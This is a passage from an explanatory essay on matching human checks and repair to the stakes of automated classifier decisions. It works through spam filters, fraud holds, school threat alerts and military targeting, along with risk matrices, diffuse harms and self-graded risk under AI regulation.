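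Accepting more risk can be reasonable. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of troops about to be overrun, when delay could lead to many deaths. They expect commanders to be more cautious in a city full of civilians. But the dial measures how much risk the commander will accept, while civilians bear much of that risk. The controller would need a limit that no setting could override, such as full checking for any building that normally has a civilian use.

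The other input, the AI's score, can also be unreliable. Lowrance and colleagues treat it as a probability, but they acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on hidden ones in winter. Its confident mistakes would then get the least checking. The researchers suggest that analysts spot-check images in which the AI found nothing, to catch missed targets. Spot-checking its most confident detections would also catch some false ones. The researchers left experiments for future work, so the paper provides no evidence of how many mistakes the final officer would stop.

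### Weakening the action

The easiest control is often a weaker action. Suppose thieves who take over a bank account steal $1,000 on average. Closing the account stops them, but closing an honest customer's account does $5,000 of harm. If the bank must either close the account or do nothing, it should close it only when the probability of theft is above 83%.

Suppose the bank can also freeze the account for a day. A freeze does $50 of harm to an honest customer and prevents 90% of the loss from theft. The bank should freeze accounts when the probability of theft is above about 5% and close them only when it is above 98%. For an account with a 90% chance of theft, closing it costs $500 on average and freezing it costs $95, so the bank saves $405 by freezing it, without improving its classifier.

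The weaker action also gives the bank time to learn more, because it can call the customer before the freeze ends. Quarantining an email instead of deleting it has the same advantage. A drone crew that watches a building for a day instead of bombing it may see children arriving for class. The main risk of waiting is that a real target may escape or attack.

Weaker actions can still do serious harm if they last too long. Gmail deletes messages from the spam folder after 30 days, so the folder protects only people who check it before then. A freeze on someone's wages may be a nuisance for a day, but after two months they may lose their home. A hold should therefore expire automatically unless someone finds a reason to extend it.

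Milder actions also affect more people, because the threshold for taking them is lower. In the bank example, freezing 100 honest customers' accounts for a day does as much harm as closing one. Similarly, an army that would strike only a few buildings may watch thousands, and the people inside lose some privacy even if nobody attacks them.

### An illustration for four kinds of system

The table shows how these ideas might apply to the four kinds of system. It is an illustration, not an existing standard.

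| System and action | Worst plausible error | Evidence required | Checks before acting | Means of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter moves a message to the junk folder | Someone misses a job offer | Measured false positive rate on recent mail | None for each message | Recipient moves it back |
| Fraud engine holds a payment | A traveler can't pay for a room at night | Precision measured by letting some suspicious payments through at random | A code sent to the customer's phone | Staff available at all hours to release the payment; compensation |
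| Threat classifier sends armed police to a school | Police shoot a student | Tests at that school with replica guns and harmless lookalikes | A trained reviewer, plus a live view or a call to someone on site | A cancellation that reaches every officer; afterwards, medical care, an inquiry and compensation |
| Targeting system recommends a strike on a building | The strike kills children in a school | Measured error rate of analysts and software together, plus recent evidence about this building from separate sources | A new image, a search for signs of civilian use, legal review, and a commander with time to refuse | None for the dead; payments to families, a public investigation and suspension of similar strikes |

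If the action that follows a classification changes, the controls should change too. A spam filter that deleted messages would need much stronger evidence than one that moved them to a spam folder. A targeting program that only suggested where to point a camera would need less evidence than one that recommended strikes, provided that nobody later used its suggestions as a target list.

### What controls cost

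A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 72 seconds. If a base detects it at that distance, a two-minute review would end after the drone arrived. Slow approvals can also keep defenses from reaching the base. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued in November is meant to reform the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

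A check is worth its delay only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that for every eight wrongful armed responses a check prevents, its delay lets one attacker hurt someone. The check then does more good than harm only if the attack is less than eight times as bad as a wrongful armed response.

When there is no time to check an action before it happens, an organization can apply some controls earlier. It can limit a defensive weapon to objects approaching a particular base, test it against friendly aircraft in advance, and let an operator shut it down. The delay before a weapon enters service is a separate problem. More testers and faster paperwork can shorten it without removing any tests.

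### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many organizations grade hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a probability category with a severity category. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rank hazards in the wrong order.

One simple matrix classifies a probability as high if it is above 50%, and a loss as high if it is above $500,000. It rates a hazard as high-risk if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The three hazards below are numerical versions of an example from Cox.

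| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Hazard B has the largest average loss and the lowest rating. An organization that dealt with medium risks first would start with the two hazards that have smaller average losses. Cox showed that a matrix can misorder hazards this way throughout when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, and that choosing priorities at random would then work better than using the matrix. Classifiers often fit this pattern, making minor mistakes frequently and disastrous ones rarely.

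Comparing average losses directly makes sense when the numbers are available, but often they aren't. People who have to guess a probability may produce a precise figure that is no better than a category. Averages also leave out differences that matter. Hazard C could bankrupt a small firm that would survive A or B, so the firm may be right to deal with C first.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't rely on a guessed probability, but its matrix is still coarse. It assigns level 3 both to software that could injure a worker badly enough to miss a day of work, with no one able to intervene, and to software that supplies information for a decision that could kill someone. Such a matrix can be reasonable for setting the minimum amount of testing, but it is a poor way to decide which of two hazards to fix first.

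### Small harms to many people

Grading a system by its worst single mistake can miss harm spread over many people. Suppose a mail service with a billion users wrongly sends one message per user to the junk folder every 40 days, or 25 million messages a day. If one in a million of those mistakes causes someone to lose a job, 25 people lose their jobs every day, but the service is still a minimal-risk system under the EU's classification.

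A regulator could limit total harm as well as the harm of each mistake, as aviation regulators did when they divided an accident budget among 100 possible failures. Frequent, minor mistakes would still need different controls from a rare disaster. Nobody can review 25 million messages by hand, but a small improvement to the filter would help everyone. The service could also remind people to check the folder where filtered messages go.

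It is harder to say how many small harms equal a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker receiving painful electric shocks from broadcasting equipment during a World Cup match. He argued that we should stop the broadcast to rescue the worker, however many viewers would miss the game. On this view, no number of late emails could justify a wrongful killing, so adding up all harms in dollars would be a mistake. But we allow driving, which brings small benefits to millions and kills some people every year. One possible difference is that the worker is already suffering, while each driver takes a small risk and shares in the benefit. Unlike a driver, someone living near a suspected target bears the risk of a mistaken strike and may get no benefit in return.

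### Who decides how dangerous a system is?

Operators usually rate the risk of their own systems, and a lower rating saves them time and money. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose product is on the high-risk list can conclude that the product poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Canadian agencies determine their system's risk level by filling in a questionnaire.

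The Pentagon's directive gives developers a similar opportunity. A weapon avoids the senior review if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected and the military doesn't intend it to work any other way. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive says officials should document why a weapon is exempt, but its working group waits for a military service or agency to ask before advising on whether a weapon needs review. A Pentagon statement reported by Breaking Defense in 2023 implied that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review. The military may have had few weapons that required one, or its programs may have designed and described their weapons to avoid it.

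The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a grade can matter. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings activated it on two flights, the crews couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

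Several rules could make it harder to justify a grade chosen for convenience. Canada requires agencies to publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge them. A regulator could treat every system as high-risk until its operator shows otherwise, and require an independent check of the operator's case, as IEC 61508 does for the most dangerous equipment. A rule could also require operators to grade a system as if human reviewers will miss its mistakes, and to lower the grade only after measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch. Under that rule, Boeing could not have used pilots' expected reactions to justify a lower grade until it had shown that ordinary pilots could correct the fault in time.
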